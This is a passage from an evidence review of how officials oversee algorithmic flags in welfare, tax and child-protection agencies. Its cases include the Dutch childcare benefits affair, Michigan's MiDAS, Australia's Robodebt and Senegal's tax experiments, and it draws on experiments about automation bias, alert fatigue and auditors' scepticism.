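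A randomized trial elsewhere in child protection supports the more hopeful reading. In *Better Together*, Grimon and Mills (2025) gave some workers an algorithm's predictions as they decided which cases to investigate. The trial included 4,681 participants or cases. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%, and the agency's surveillance of Black children also fell. Workers shifted their investigations toward children at greater risk without mechanically following the predictions. In simulations, workers and the algorithm together outperformed the algorithm alone.

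Such results depend on what workers do with the information. Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, gave caseworkers in public employment agencies predictions of how long each job seeker would stay unemployed, hoping that they would put more effort into people at risk of long unemployment. The caseworkers revised their views in response and changed how they worked, but not in the way the agencies had intended. They fitted the predictions to their own ideas about whom it was worth helping, or to their own incentives, rather than deferring blindly.

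### Polish job centres

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a computer program meant to measure unemployed people's prospects of work. An employee interviewed each person and entered the answers, and the program gave each entry between 0 and 8 points, according to GISWatch, a series of civil society reports on digital rights. The total put the person into one of three profiles, which determined the help he or she could apply for. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, found that the system shut many people out of job programmes and left them no right to appeal. Like fraud reviewers, the employees received a computer's assessment of a person and could change it, though this program did not look for fraud.

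According to official figures, staff changed the profile in fewer than one case in a hundred. We can't tell why from this figure alone. The program may have been nearly always right, but nobody could have known that without an independent check. Staff may have deferred to it. Or they may have steered the result before it appeared, since they conducted the interview and typed in the answers, and a count of overrides would miss this.

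Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, argues that research on oversight has focused on the limits of the human mind and neglected the setting in which officials work. In a mixed-methods study of the Polish tool, she identifies four kinds of factors that affect how well frontline staff oversee a system: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology.

The missing right of appeal shows how a policy can weaken a reviewer. An employee whose clients cannot appeal seldom learns which profiles were wrong, and so has little reason to distrust the next one. Organisation would cover such things as caseloads and whether managers ask about overrides. Professionalism might mean whether employees see themselves as advisers who use their own judgement or as people who fill in a form. Technology might mean how much of the calculation they can see and how many steps it takes to change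 the result. None of these factors requires an employee to have any particular faith in computers.

The categories overlap. For example, a program's requirement that reviewers justify every change in writing is a feature of the technology, but a manager chose it, perhaps because a ministry wanted few exceptions. Who can change a factor may matter more to an agency than which category it belongs to, and that person is rarely the reviewer.

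### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

About 583,000 Dutch households receive childcare benefit, according to the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. In 2013 the benefits office, then part of the tax authority, adopted a program called the risk classification model. Every month, before the benefits went out, the program scored new applications and changes to existing ones by the risk that they were inaccurate, and sent those it selected to an official for manual review. It gave higher scores to applicants without Dutch nationality. It also used the age of the applicant's citizen service number, which would tend to be lower for a recent immigrant. In July 2020 the data protection authority found that the use of nationality had been unnecessary and discriminatory.

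A human official reviewed the file, knowing that the software had scored it as risky but not why. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that officials had no access to details about the information behind a score, and its *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) makes the same point about the manual review itself. Without a reason, officials had nothing to disagree with. If the screen had shown that a foreign passport had raised the score, an official could have discounted it or complained.

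The official could only search the file for errors, and childcare files often contained them. Parents lost their benefit over a missing signature on the contract with the childcare provider, or because they had paid their own share of the fees late or incompletely. The authority then demanded large sums back at once and labelled the parents as fraudsters. An official who found a missing signature had identified a real error, not deferred to a machine. The harm came from rules under which a small error was grounds for reclaiming everything, and from an office that treated inaccuracy as fraud without asking about intent.

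The office also had a reason to keep finding errors. According to Amnesty International, the tax authority had to show that its data-driven fraud detection recovered enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover its costs. Dismissing a flag recovered no money. The official reviewing a file also did not know why the program had picked it. Parents could have supplied evidence that the flag was wrong, but they often got no answer when they asked what was missing or which information was false.

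The scandal became public in 2018 and brought down the Dutch cabinet in 2021. By then the authorities had falsely accused tens of thousands of parents, some of whom lost their homes. The scoring model caused only part of this harm, as Amnesty International, a campaigning organisation that worked largely from official documents, stresses. Harsh laws, obstructed appeals and a refusal to listen to whistle-blowers did much of the damage, and some of it would have happened even if the office had picked its files at random. But random selection would not have subjected foreign parents to extra checks for being foreign.

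### Minds or working conditions

The comparison between Allegheny and the Netherlands supports the view that reviewers resist bad flags when they have good information and time, but it is not enough on its own, because the two offices also differed in their laws, their incentives and what counted as a mistake. HMRC's Child Benefit exercise comes closer to a fair test, because the same agency reviewed the same kind of flag under two sets of conditions. In the pilot, a payroll check removed 12% of the matches. HMRC left this check out of the first review in the rollout, and when it later ran a simplified version, 22% of the suspended families got their payments back. The rollout's flags were also worse, because they reached further back in time, so the missing check does not explain the whole difference. But it is enough to explain why those families lost their benefit, without assuming that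 reviewers deferred to the flags.

The experiments, though limited, support the same conclusion. They give little reason to think that officials trust a machine more than they would trust a colleague, and participants rejected good advice at least as readily as they accepted bad advice. If automation bias were strong and general, the 951 professionals in Italy and Germany who received advice from an AI would have followed it far more than they did.

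Psychology still matters, however. Working conditions probably do most to determine how many false flags reviewers accept: whether they can see the reason for a flag, have time to check it, hear about past mistakes and risk more by dismissing a flag than by accepting it. Psychology seems to matter more for who those flags concern, since people more readily believe what they already expect. An agency could therefore reduce its false positives by giving reviewers better records and shorter queues, and still find that the innocent people whose flags they accept are disproportionately foreign or poor.

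The main gap in the evidence is how officials review flags after ten years of working with such software. Allegheny's staff had learned to judge calls before they saw a score, and participants in the experiments were using their AI for the first time. If years of accurate scores teach people to stop checking, automation bias develops partly on the job, and today's experiments underestimate it.

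## When reviewers dismiss flags they should pursue

Most fraud software is wrong so often that officials learn to doubt its flags rather than accept them unchecked. At the 16% precision of the earlier example, a reviewer who opens 100 flagged files finds nothing wrong in 84 of them. After some months of this, the reviewer may start to skim and close files that deserved a second look. Researchers use the term alert fatigue for this growing inattention after many false or useless alerts.

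Reviewers also dismiss flags for reasons that have nothing to do with fatigue. Sometimes the check would cost more than it could recover, and closing the file is the right decision. Sometimes a reviewer has more files than hours and never properly reads this one. And some reviewers see the problem clearly but let it go, because their manager counts the hours they spend on checks that find nothing. (A procurement official may also close a flag to protect a colleague, which is a form of corruption.)

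These causes need different remedies, and an agency can partly tell them apart from its own records. If reviewers are tiring, they will dismiss more flags as the months pass even though the flags are no worse. If they lack time, they will do well on the files they read but leave the others unopened or close them in bulk. If they have no reward for pursuing flags, they will record the suspicious detail in their notes, but no enquiry will follow.

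### When dismissal is right

A reviewer should pursue a flag only if the chance that it is right, multiplied by the expected gain from a true flag, exceeds the cost of checking. That cost includes the harm to an honest person:

p × G > c + (1 − p) × h

Here p is the chance the flag is right, G is the gain if it is right, c is the cost of staff time, and h is the harm a check does to an innocent person.

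According to DWP's figures, a Universal Credit review costs about £310 and saves £4,800 for each claim with an error. At a precision of 16%, the expected saving is £768 per review, which is £458 more than the review costs. Since 84 of every 100 people checked are honest, the check is worthwhile as long as it does less than about £545 of harm to each of them. A letter and a telephone interview probably do less harm than that to most people, but months without an income can easily do more.

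When the sum at stake is smaller, a check may lose money. Carer's Allowance is a British benefit for people who spend at least 35 hours a week looking after someone disabled. The average new overpayment that DWP found in 2023-24 was £988, according to the National Audit Office's *Carer's Allowance* (2024). At 16% precision the expected gain is only £158, so a £310 check would lose money unless precision reached at least 31%. But a check also stops later payments. If the overpayment would otherwise have run for another three months, at £76.75 a week, the expected gain rises to £318 and the check just pays for itself, leaving aside any harm to honest carers. DWP told the auditors that Carer's Allowance cases take less work than most, which also favors checking.

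The 16% is an average, so a reviewer should judge each flag by its own chance of being right. The highest-scoring flags in the queue may be right half the time and the lowest-scoring hardly ever. *The National Fraud Initiative in Scotland 2022*, a report on a data-matching exercise among public bodies, advises them to put high-risk matches first and make the best use of limited resources. Officials who follow this advice will rightly leave some true matches alone. So neither a high dismissal rate nor a fraud later found in a closed file proves that reviewers were careless.

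### Rare targets and ignored alarms

People are also more likely to miss things that are rare. In 2005 the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to search for tools in cluttered images resembling luggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did, although the tools were no harder to see. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe reported a similar effect among radiologists in 2013. The radiologists missed 30% of cancers in mammograms slipped into their ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare, and 12% when half the images in a session showed cancer.

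In the rare-target effect, observers who seldom find anything tend to give up each search sooner and want stronger evidence before reporting a target. The stricter standard is partly sensible, because when targets are rare an ambiguous shape probably isn't one. Unlike alert fatigue, the effect doesn't require earlier false alarms from a machine, and it can appear within a single session.

For a fraud office, the relevant rate is the share of flags in the queue that are true, which is usually higher than the share of irregular claims among all claims. A queue with 16% precision is closest to a middle condition in the 2005 experiment, in which one image in ten contained a tool and volunteers missed 16% of the tools. That suggests reviewers would miss a moderate share of true flags. But reading someone's bank statements isn't much like scanning a picture, and nobody seems to have measured the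 effect on fraud files.

The term alert fatigue spread from hospitals, where prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, doses and drugs that interact. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed the early studies in 2006 and found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. A 2024 meta-analysis by Mariano Felisberto and colleagues found a rate of about 90% for drug interaction alerts. Many of those overrides were presumably correct, since a doctor may prescribe two interacting drugs on purpose and watch the patient closely.

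In a 2017 study, Jessica Ancker and colleagues looked for the cause of such overrides in the records of 112 primary care clinicians. The more reminders clinicians got in one patient visit, the less likely they were to accept each one, and repeated reminders about the same patient lowered acceptance further. But acceptance of a newly introduced alert did not fall over time, so the cause looks more like overload than a slow loss of trust. If fraud offices work the same way, software that flags the same family every month for a reason the family has already explained will do more damage than software that is wrong about a different family each time.

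### What auditors do with red flags

The experiments closest to fraud review come from private auditing firms, which check companies' accounts. Auditors are supposed to show professional scepticism, a questioning attitude that leads them to investigate when pieces of evidence conflict.

In *Data Analytics and Skeptical Actions*, Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues (2020) tested how practising auditors responded to red flags from an analytic tool, and varied how often the tool produced false positives. The auditors were less sceptical when false positives were more common. Consistent rewards for scepticism made them significantly more sceptical, but only when false positives were less common. The study was still an unpublished working paper in 2025, according to co-author Joseph Brazel's CV.

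A rested and conscientious auditor might also dismiss these flags, so the dismissals alone don't establish alert fatigue. If a tool is usually wrong, each of its flags deserves less work, and a reward does not make a flag more likely to be right. To show fatigue, the researchers would need evidence that auditors ignored flags that were worth pursuing even at the higher rate of false positives. Either way, an agency whose software is mostly wrong should probably improve the software before trying to motivate the staff.

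Rewards can also backfire. Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer, in *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?*, studied what they call costly scepticism, a justified check that cost money and found nothing. Auditing firms judge junior staff largely on whether they keep to their time budgets. Earlier research by Brazel and others found that supervisors mark down an auditor for such a check even when they agree it was appropriate, and even when they approved it beforehand.

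The experiment involved 112 auditors from one international firm, who had about three years' experience on average. Each read that they had recently made extra checks at a manufacturing company, and that these had found no error, annoyed the client and gone over budget. Half then learned that their manager had rated this work "exceeded expectations", and the other half "met expectations", which auditors do not regard as a reward. Next they examined the company's sales, which had grown by 9% while its customers, patents and workforce had shrunk by 1%, 21% or 41%, depending on the group. They had to decide whether the sales figure needed more work.

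Among auditors without the reward, the share who wanted more work rose from 35% for the mildest red flag to 70% for the most severe. Among rewarded auditors, the share hardly changed with severity and was 44% for the most severe flag. Rewarded auditors were also less likely to say they would mention a severe flag to their manager (53% against 79%). They had noticed the mismatch, since both groups rated it as larger when it was larger, but those ratings were linked to action only in the unrewarded group. Brazel and colleagues think the rewarded auditors saw the good rating as luck and decided to quit while they were ahead.

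Each of the six groups had about 18 auditors, so the gap between 70% and 44% is roughly five people. Across all severity levels, the two groups were about equally likely to ask for more work. The case that the reward backfired therefore depends on a statistical model, in which the reward made auditors feel they ranked higher among their peers, and those who felt this way investigated less.

The journal version, published in 2022, added two experiments, which are described in *Study Highlights Challenges of Encouraging Skepticism in Financial Statement Auditors*, a news release from Brazel's university, NC State. In one, 36 professional auditors reacted to the reward as the first group had, but 52 accounting graduate students became more likely to investigate. The students hadn't yet learned to be surprised by praise for a fruitless check. In the other, half of the 71 students read that their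 supervisor consistently supported such checks, which led to a larger increase in following up red flags. Managers who praise every fruitless enquiry may therefore change what staff expect, whereas praising only one a year may achieve little or even do harm.

Experience can also make auditors reluctant to suspect fraud. Mark Peecher, who ran an experiment with Jessen Hobson and two others on detecting deception, told the University of Illinois news bureau that new auditors see fraud where there is none and learn not to "cry wolf". In the experiment, a prompt to look for deception helped experienced auditors, but students given the same prompt did no better than chance. If experienced fraud officials have learned the same reluctance, a reminder may help them, but it won't make up for a recruit's lack of experience.

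Fraud office staff usually receive flags from software built by others, which may also matter. In *Inheriting vs. Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors’ Professional Skepticism*, Li, Brazel and colleagues (2023) gave 173 Dutch auditors a similar case, in which one of five charts revealed the red flag. Some auditors first helped develop the charts. They wrote down which data they would use, read that they had spent many hours on the work, and drew one chart. Others learned that a colleague called Sam had made the charts, and some of these also got a memo describing Sam's work and the hours it had taken. Everyone in these groups then saw the same five charts.

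| | Wanted more testing | Raised the red flag with the client's management or their own manager |
|---|---|---|
| Helped to develop the charts | 54% | 37% |
| Inherited them | 26% | 21% |
| Inherited them with a memo | 34% | 47% |

Inheriting the charts had a large effect on extra testing (first column) and a weaker effect, which could be chance, on talking about the red flag (second column). With the memo, extra testing rose from 26% to 34%, which was not statistically significant, while talking about the red flag rose from 21% to 47%, which was. When the study appeared in a journal in 2025, Brazel called the 34% "substantially better" in NC State's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Some Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests*. The working paper doesn't support that description of extra testing, but it does support a claim that the memo got people talking about the red flag, which is often the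 most important step for a junior reviewer.

The groups did not differ significantly in how many auditors noticed the red flag or in how reliable they thought the charts were. Li and colleagues attribute the difference in how often auditors raised it to a sense of ownership, since people feel more responsible for a test they helped to make. Another group, which got the raw figures without charts, raised the red flag 53% of the time, far more often than the auditors who inherited charts. This group also spent longer on the figures than the auditors who had helped to develop the charts. An inherited tool may therefore be worse than no tool, at least when staff have time to read the data themselves.

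A memo costs an agency almost nothing. HMRC could have used one to tell the temporary workers on its Child Benefit exercise how the Home Office had matched the flights and where the match was weak. Knowing the method might have led them to pursue good flags with more conviction, and knowing its weak points could have helped them dismiss bad ones. But the experiment tested only a true red flag, so it cannot show whether a memo makes reviewers more discerning or just more likely to pursue any flag.

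All these auditors worked for firms paid by the clients they audited, so they had reason to fear annoying those clients. Benefit officials have no such client, and their incentives can favor pursuing flags, as they did in the Dutch childcare benefits office. Time limits probably affect both groups, though. A reviewer who must finish one case a day has a reason to avoid pursuing a flag that would take three days.

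### Matches that nobody worked

The best-documented cause of missed flags in government is a shortage of staff. Carer's Allowance is a clear example, though an unusual one because the people harmed were mostly the claimants. Someone who earns even £1 over the weekly limit loses the whole allowance for that week. At the 2024-25 rate of £81.90, a carer who exceeds the limit every week for a year without reporting it owes £4,259. A quick check helps a carer who made an honest mistake, because it keeps the debt small.

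DWP had the data to make those checks. Between 2016 and 2018, its staff investigated an average of 380 cases a month out of 3,220 that merited investigation, or 12%, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into overpayments of Carer’s Allowance*. With enough staff, DWP would have stopped the overpayments earlier for around two thirds of the carers who owed more than £2,500 because they had not declared their earnings correctly. It later decided not to investigate every remaining old case, because it expected a new system to catch any ongoing overpayments.

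The new system, the Verify Earnings and Pensions Service, compares claims with earnings data from HMRC. DWP first cut the forecast number of alerts from 380,000 to 75,000 by revising the rules, for instance on fluctuating income and one-off payments, according to a parliamentary question reproduced by Parallel Parliament. Even so, staff investigated only 47% of the available cases in 2022-23. Of the 50,000 they investigated, 12,600 (25%) led them to detect or prevent an overpayment.

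These figures imply that about 56,000 cases were not investigated that year. If overpayments were as common in these cases as in the investigated ones, about 14,000 overpayments continued for longer than necessary. The real number is probably lower, because staff are likely to have investigated the most promising cases first.

Some of the neglected cases may not have been worth a check, but DWP's costs suggest that many were. DWP estimated that its counter-fraud and debt staff spent around £24 million on Carer's Allowance in 2023-24, which it considers an overestimate, and it identified £59.2 million of new overpayments that year. It told the National Audit Office that it stopped at about half because investigating more would mean moving staff from other work.

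The charity Carers UK blames DWP's slowness for the large debts of many carers who unknowingly went over the limit. DWP credits the same alerts with reducing fraud and error in the benefit from 5.2% in 2020 to 3.9% in 2025. Both claims may be true. The average new overpayment fell from £1,471 in 2019-20 to £988 in 2023-24, which the National Audit Office takes as a sign that DWP was finding overpayments earlier.

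The National Fraud Initiative, which compares the records of public bodies across the UK every two years, shows the same problem in local government. After the 2020-21 exercise, auditors in Wales criticised some councils for reviewing very few of their matches, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Audit Wales criticises councils that only review handful of National Fraud Initiative matches*. In Audit Scotland's *National Fraud Initiative 2018/19*, the auditors told some bodies to act faster and make sure they had enough staff to investigate.

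Two Welsh councils show what a thorough review can find. In the 2022-23 National Fraud Initiative, Swansea gave its housing waiting list matches to dedicated staff in its fraud team, who reviewed all of them instead of a sample. The council removed 120 of the 124 applicants taken off waiting lists across Wales, according to Audit Wales' *The National Fraud Initiative in Wales 2022-23* (2024). In Newport, one experienced officer reviewed every match on the council tax discount for people who live alone. Newport cancelled 627 discounts, 30% of the Welsh total, though it has only about 5% of the Welsh population.

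Only nine of the 22 councils in Wales cancelled any single-person discounts through the exercise, and it is hard to believe that the other 13 had none to cancel. This doesn't prove that councils other than Swansea missed hundreds of cases. Some may have cleaned their lists earlier, and Swansea expects to find fewer next time because it has now cleaned its own.

Besides recovering money, pursuing a match can reveal a faulty procedure. Anglesey found 299 disabled parking badges still in circulation after their holders had died. Its internal auditors discovered that nobody was telling the office that handled the badges about deaths. The council is now changing its procedures, which should prevent the same flags from recurring.

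None of this shows that fraud officials suffer from alert fatigue. Audit offices count the matches that staff never processed, but not those that an official opened and closed despite good reason to pursue them. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on false positives with benefit or tax officials, and no agency appears to have published how often the same reviewers dismissed similar flags in their first and twelfth months.

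## What human judgement changed in four administrations

Measuring what a reviewer adds requires knowing what would have happened to the same cases without one, and agencies seldom collect that information. Michigan, Australia, Senegal and Amsterdam come closer than most to providing it. Michigan reopened tens of thousands of fraud findings, some made by a computer alone and some also handled by an investigator. Australia removed most of the people from a process that had depended on them. Senegal's tax administration compared officials with algorithms twice and got opposite results. Amsterdam tested for bias in both its caseworkers and the software it hoped would take over their first check.

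### Michigan's fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer system called MiDAS decide that claimants had committed fraud and charge them a penalty. In some cases nobody at the agency worked on the file first, while in others an investigator handled the case after the system raised it. The agency ended the fully automatic findings in August 2015 and later reviewed the old ones. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) gives the results for people who had never appealed.

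| | Computer alone | Computer, then an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share that the agency reversed | 85% | 44% |
| Number reversed (approximate) | 34,200 | 9,900 |

Altogether the agency withdrew about 70% of these findings. The reversal rate was about half as high where an investigator had been involved, but this doesn't mean investigators halved the errors.

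The agency did not assign cases to the two routes at random. The system closed some cases on the information it had and passed others to an investigator. The cases it passed on may have had better evidence of fraud from the start, perhaps because an employer had already answered a question about them. They would then have survived a later review more often whatever the investigator did. Or they may have been the unclear cases, in which case investigators did better than the table suggests.

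The review also left out claimants whom investigators had cleared, because it covered only cases that ended in a penalty. The second column would look the same whether investigators had received 30,000 cases and cleared 7,400 people or received 22,589 and cleared nobody.

Even the size of the groups is uncertain. In May 2017 the agency counted about 28,000 findings with some staff involvement, out of roughly 50,000. In August it counted 22,589 out of 62,784. It must have added cases, and it may have moved some from one group to the other.

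Still, 44% is a poor result. Investigators signed off on nearly 10,000 fraud accusations that their own agency later withdrew. Appeals would have exposed few of these mistakes, because only 4,955 fraud cases from the period, about 7% of the total, were resolved on appeal.

By May 2017, partway through its review, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had reviewed 14,454 of the cases that staff had handled and reversed 6,872 of them (47.5%). It explained some of the mistakes in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

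| Why the agency reversed the finding | Share of reversals | Cases (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| It had averaged the claimant's wages over a whole quarter | 72% | 4,950 |
| It reached the claimant and learned something new | 15% | 1,030 |
| Information had arrived after the decision | 7.5% | 515 |
| It had not overpaid the claimant at all | 5% | 345 |
| The state's hearings office had sent the case back | 0.5% | 35 |

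Averaging alone brought down about a third of all the findings in the batch. The other reasons together brought down 13%.

In August the agency gave a different main reason, saying that in most reversals from the whole review, claimants had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat. Both accounts can be true if the computer-only findings were reversed mainly for lack of intent. Wage records don't show intent, but an investigator could have asked the claimant about it.

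### Why averaging fails

Suppose a warehouse worker earns $1,000 a week for the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses her job, and claims unemployment benefit for the remaining seven weeks, truthfully reporting no earnings for them. Her employer reports $6,000 for the quarter. If the agency divides that by 13, it gets about $462 a week, and she appears to have hidden that amount in each of the seven weeks she claimed, or $3,231 in total.

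In general, if someone works m weeks out of n at a wage of w, averaging moves this much pay into weeks when the person had none:

w × m × (n − m) / n

The error from spreading earnings evenly over a quarter is zero only for someone who worked every week or no week at all, and it is largest for someone who worked half the time. People who claim unemployment benefit have usually worked for only part of the period, so the method fails for the people the agency used it on. It also assigns real fraud to the wrong weeks. A man who claimed benefit all quarter and secretly earned $1,000 in each of two weeks would appear to have earned about $154 every week, and the agency would accuse him over 11 weeks in which he did nothing wrong.

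An investigator who opened the warehouse worker's file would have found $6,000 in wages, seven claims reporting no income, and an office practice of dividing wages by 13. The file would have matched the flag because the flag came from the same numbers and the same division. Only a weekly payroll record could have shown the mistake, and the investigator would have had to get it from the employer.

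That was hard even for the later reviewers. The US Department of Labor had by then disallowed averaging as proof that someone had worked in a particular week, so the agency reversed these cases unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown. It said that employers were often difficult to persuade to provide one. Some of the 4,950 people may therefore have cheated, but the agency had no proof either way and should not have accused them.

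The agency owed a refund in 13% of the reversed cases in the batch, and in many of the others it had never collected any of the penalty. Refunds from the whole review came to more than $20.8 million.

### Robodebt

Australia's welfare administration made the same mistake on a larger scale in a scheme known as Robodebt, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019 (Australian Public Service Commission, *Part A*). The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the retired judge Catherine Holmes, investigated the scheme. Her overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes both its method and the one it replaced.

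For years the Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid benefits, had compared the earnings people reported to it with what their employers reported to the tax office. Staff treated a mismatch as a reason to look further. Each year they selected about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest likelihood of an overpayment. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the person and, if that didn't explain the mismatch, required the employer to give details of the pay. Officers averaged a person's income only in limited circumstances, and often with the person's agreement that the figure was right. The Canberra Times reported that a former compliance officer in Queensland gave the inquiry a similar account of the old system.

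Robodebt made the tax office's pay figure the starting point, and DHS asked the person to confirm or correct it online. If the person didn't answer, agreed with the figure, or could not document a different one, the system spread the pay evenly over the fortnights of the period the employer had given, often the whole financial year. It raised a debt wherever the averaged amount exceeded what the person could earn without losing benefit.

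A hypothetical student works full time for half the tax year at A$2,000 a fortnight, and draws a benefit for the other 13 fortnights, when she earns nothing. She owes nothing, but her tax record shows A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight over the year. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$150 a fortnight (a made-up rule, but typical of such benefits), the system calculates that DHS overpaid her by A$425 a fortnight, or A$5,525 in total, and could add a 10% penalty. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, a Conversation article by someone who wrote an expert report for the inquiry, explains that students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

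She might also have made things worse by answering. Some people logged on, saw the right employer and the right total for the year, and confirmed both. DHS had not warned them that it would use their answer to average their pay.

The government removed people from the process because the expected savings depended on it. It had identified 866,857 possible overpayments for the three financial years from 2010 to 2013, which officers would have needed more than 40 years to review at the old rate. The designers of the letters deliberately left out the compliance division's telephone number so that people would have to respond online, and compliance officers had instructions to send callers to the website. In September 2016 DHS moved from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week, as many cases as its officers used to review in a year.

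The pilots in 2015 had shown that only about 40% of people made contact. Many letters went to old addresses or to online accounts that former claimants no longer read. By late January 2017, DHS had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. Many of them could not have defended themselves, because the debts went back as far as five years and DHS's website had told people to keep payslips for six months.

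Holmes counts the removal of compliance officers among the main differences from the old practice, but having staff do the work would not by itself have prevented false debts. In 2015 DHS also ran a manual version of the scheme, in which staff did the work that the online system later took over. They still relied on the tax office's figure to raise a debt when a person didn't respond. DHS never properly evaluated the manual version before the rollout, so there is no error rate to compare with the automated one. But the student in the example would have got the same false debt from an officer applying that rule as from the computer. Officers were useful under the old system because their telephone calls and letters to employers brought in facts that the tax record did not contain.

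Several people noticed that the rule was wrong. By law, a person's benefit depends on their income in each fortnight, and government lawyers had warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with that. Members of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals set aside some debts because an average does not show what a person earned in a particular fortnight. DHS corrected those cases but went on averaging everyone else's pay. This was easier to do because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level.

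The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government, reported in April 2017 that the debts the system raised were accurate, based on the information available. Officials had given the Ombudsman a misleading account of the legal advice. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (March 2026) concluded that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation, and that another had intentionally misled colleagues when the original proposal to ministers was being prepared. It cleared four other people, including the minister who had taken the proposal forward.

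The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, two months after its senior legal adviser told it that averages could not establish a debt without further evidence. It later refunded A$746 million to some 381,000 people and cancelled A$1.751 billion of debts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended legal reforms, and also that the welfare agency consult frontline staff when it designs a programme and give them a proper way to report problems.

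### Tax audits in Senegal

The Michigan and Australian cases show only what happened when officials and computers applied the same bad rule. Senegal's tax administration let researchers compare officials' choices with those of a reasonably good rule. Inspectors had traditionally chosen which firms to audit, using a few rules of thumb such as leaving out firms with low turnover and those audited recently. From 2018, a risk score determined about half of the audits in the participating tax offices (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022, *How to target enforcement at scale?*).

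The score used two kinds of warning sign. One was a conflict between a firm's tax return and outside records, such as customs data showing more imports than were consistent with the return. The other was a return that looked unusual compared with those of similar firms. The researchers used a simple formula that inspectors could understand, partly because there were too few records of past audits to train a machine-learning model.

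Teams of inspectors carried out full audits at firms' premises, which could take up to a year, and individual inspectors did desk audits from the office. For full audits, each tax unit picked half of the firms and the other half were selected by score. For desk audits, inspectors picked 45% of the firms, another 45% were selected by score and the remaining 10% were selected at random.

Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats*, report that, compared with audits chosen by inspectors, those chosen by the score were 17 percentage points less likely to take place, detected 47% less evasion and were less cost-effective.

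These are revised figures from January 2026, and the gap has changed a good deal between versions. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) put it at 18 points and 89%. In the 2022 version, the two methods uncovered similar rates of evasion, but inspectors picked larger firms. The score did not beat the inspectors overall in any of the three versions, and that finding should probably carry more weight than the 47%.

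The researchers attribute the result to the inspectors' expertise, the complexity of the task and the limits of the data. They estimate that even a machine-learning model would have raised detected evasion only moderately. Only about 28% of taxpayers appeared in the outside records. In the 2022 analysis, the score was more likely than inspectors to uncover evasion at firms with such records, and less likely at firms without them. Even without a customs record, an inspector who knows that a restaurant is full every night can doubt its declared sales.

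However, the same inspectors audited both sets of firms. Their pay and promotion did not depend on which audits they worked hard on, and their superiors pressed them to treat both sets equally. But an inspector who had chosen a firm on a hunch would naturally investigate it harder than a firm picked by a formula. In the earlier experiment on charts, auditors who inherited a tool pursued its red flag less often than those who had helped to make it, and something similar may have happened in Senegal. The inspectors' advantage therefore probably reflects both better choices and greater effort, and the experiment can't separate them.

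Some inspectors may have skipped an audit because they knew there was nothing to find, and others because they disliked the scoring formula. For some firms, the researchers also gave inspectors the main risks the score had detected, along with the outside data about them. This made inspectors more likely to start the audit but did not significantly increase what they found.

Choosing audits by formula did not reduce corruption either, which may disappoint reformers who see inspectors' discretion as the source of bribes. The formula only determined which firms were visited, so inspectors could still offer to understate their findings in return for a bribe.

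### Property values in Dakar

Senegal's other experiment concerned property tax in Dakar, the capital, and had the opposite result. Owners pay a yearly tax on their property's rental value, but few rental contracts are on record, so officials had to estimate it house by house. In *Discretion versus algorithms*, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) tested this practice during a new property census between 2021 and 2023. They randomly split 94 neighbourhoods, with more than 41,600 properties, into two halves. In one half, officials set the values by judgement. In the other, an algorithm predicted them from satellite images and from building features that officials recorded on a tablet.

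The researchers then applied a second algorithm to the same neighbourhoods, using only remotely collected data and nothing the officials had entered. They commissioned certified property assessors to value 2,289 properties as a benchmark. Compared with the officials' judgement, the first algorithm cut the average gap between the tax value and the assessors' value by 45%, and the second cut it by 56%. Officials had entered some building features wrongly, which introduced errors into the first algorithm's estimates.

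The officials' errors also favored owners of expensive properties. The law implied a tax rate of 8.6% for the most expensive fifth of properties, but the officials' valuations produced an effective rate of 1.7%, less than half the 3.8% for the cheapest fifth. The two algorithms raised the rate for the most expensive fifth to 5.2% and 6.6%.

Knebelmann and colleagues tested whether officials undervalued villas because the owners were paying them to. They showed officials photographs of properties and asked them for a value, with no owner present and nothing to gain. The officials undervalued expensive properties just as they had in the field, and whether they had met the owner during the real visit made little difference to this pattern. The researchers conclude that the officials didn't know what expensive houses were worth. The officials were also biased, valuing the same photographed property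 31% lower if they read that the owner was retired.

For the cheapest fifth of properties, however, officials were less likely than the algorithm to set the value too high. They also came much closer to the algorithm's overall accuracy when they had met the owner or when someone was renting the property. Knebelmann and colleagues suggest leaving that fifth to the officials and using the algorithm that takes no input from them for the rest.

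The comparison somewhat favored the algorithms, because the researchers had calibrated them on assessors' valuations, which also served as the benchmark. The algorithms still did better than the officials on properties held back from the calibration, and after the researchers recalibrated them on values from their own surveys.

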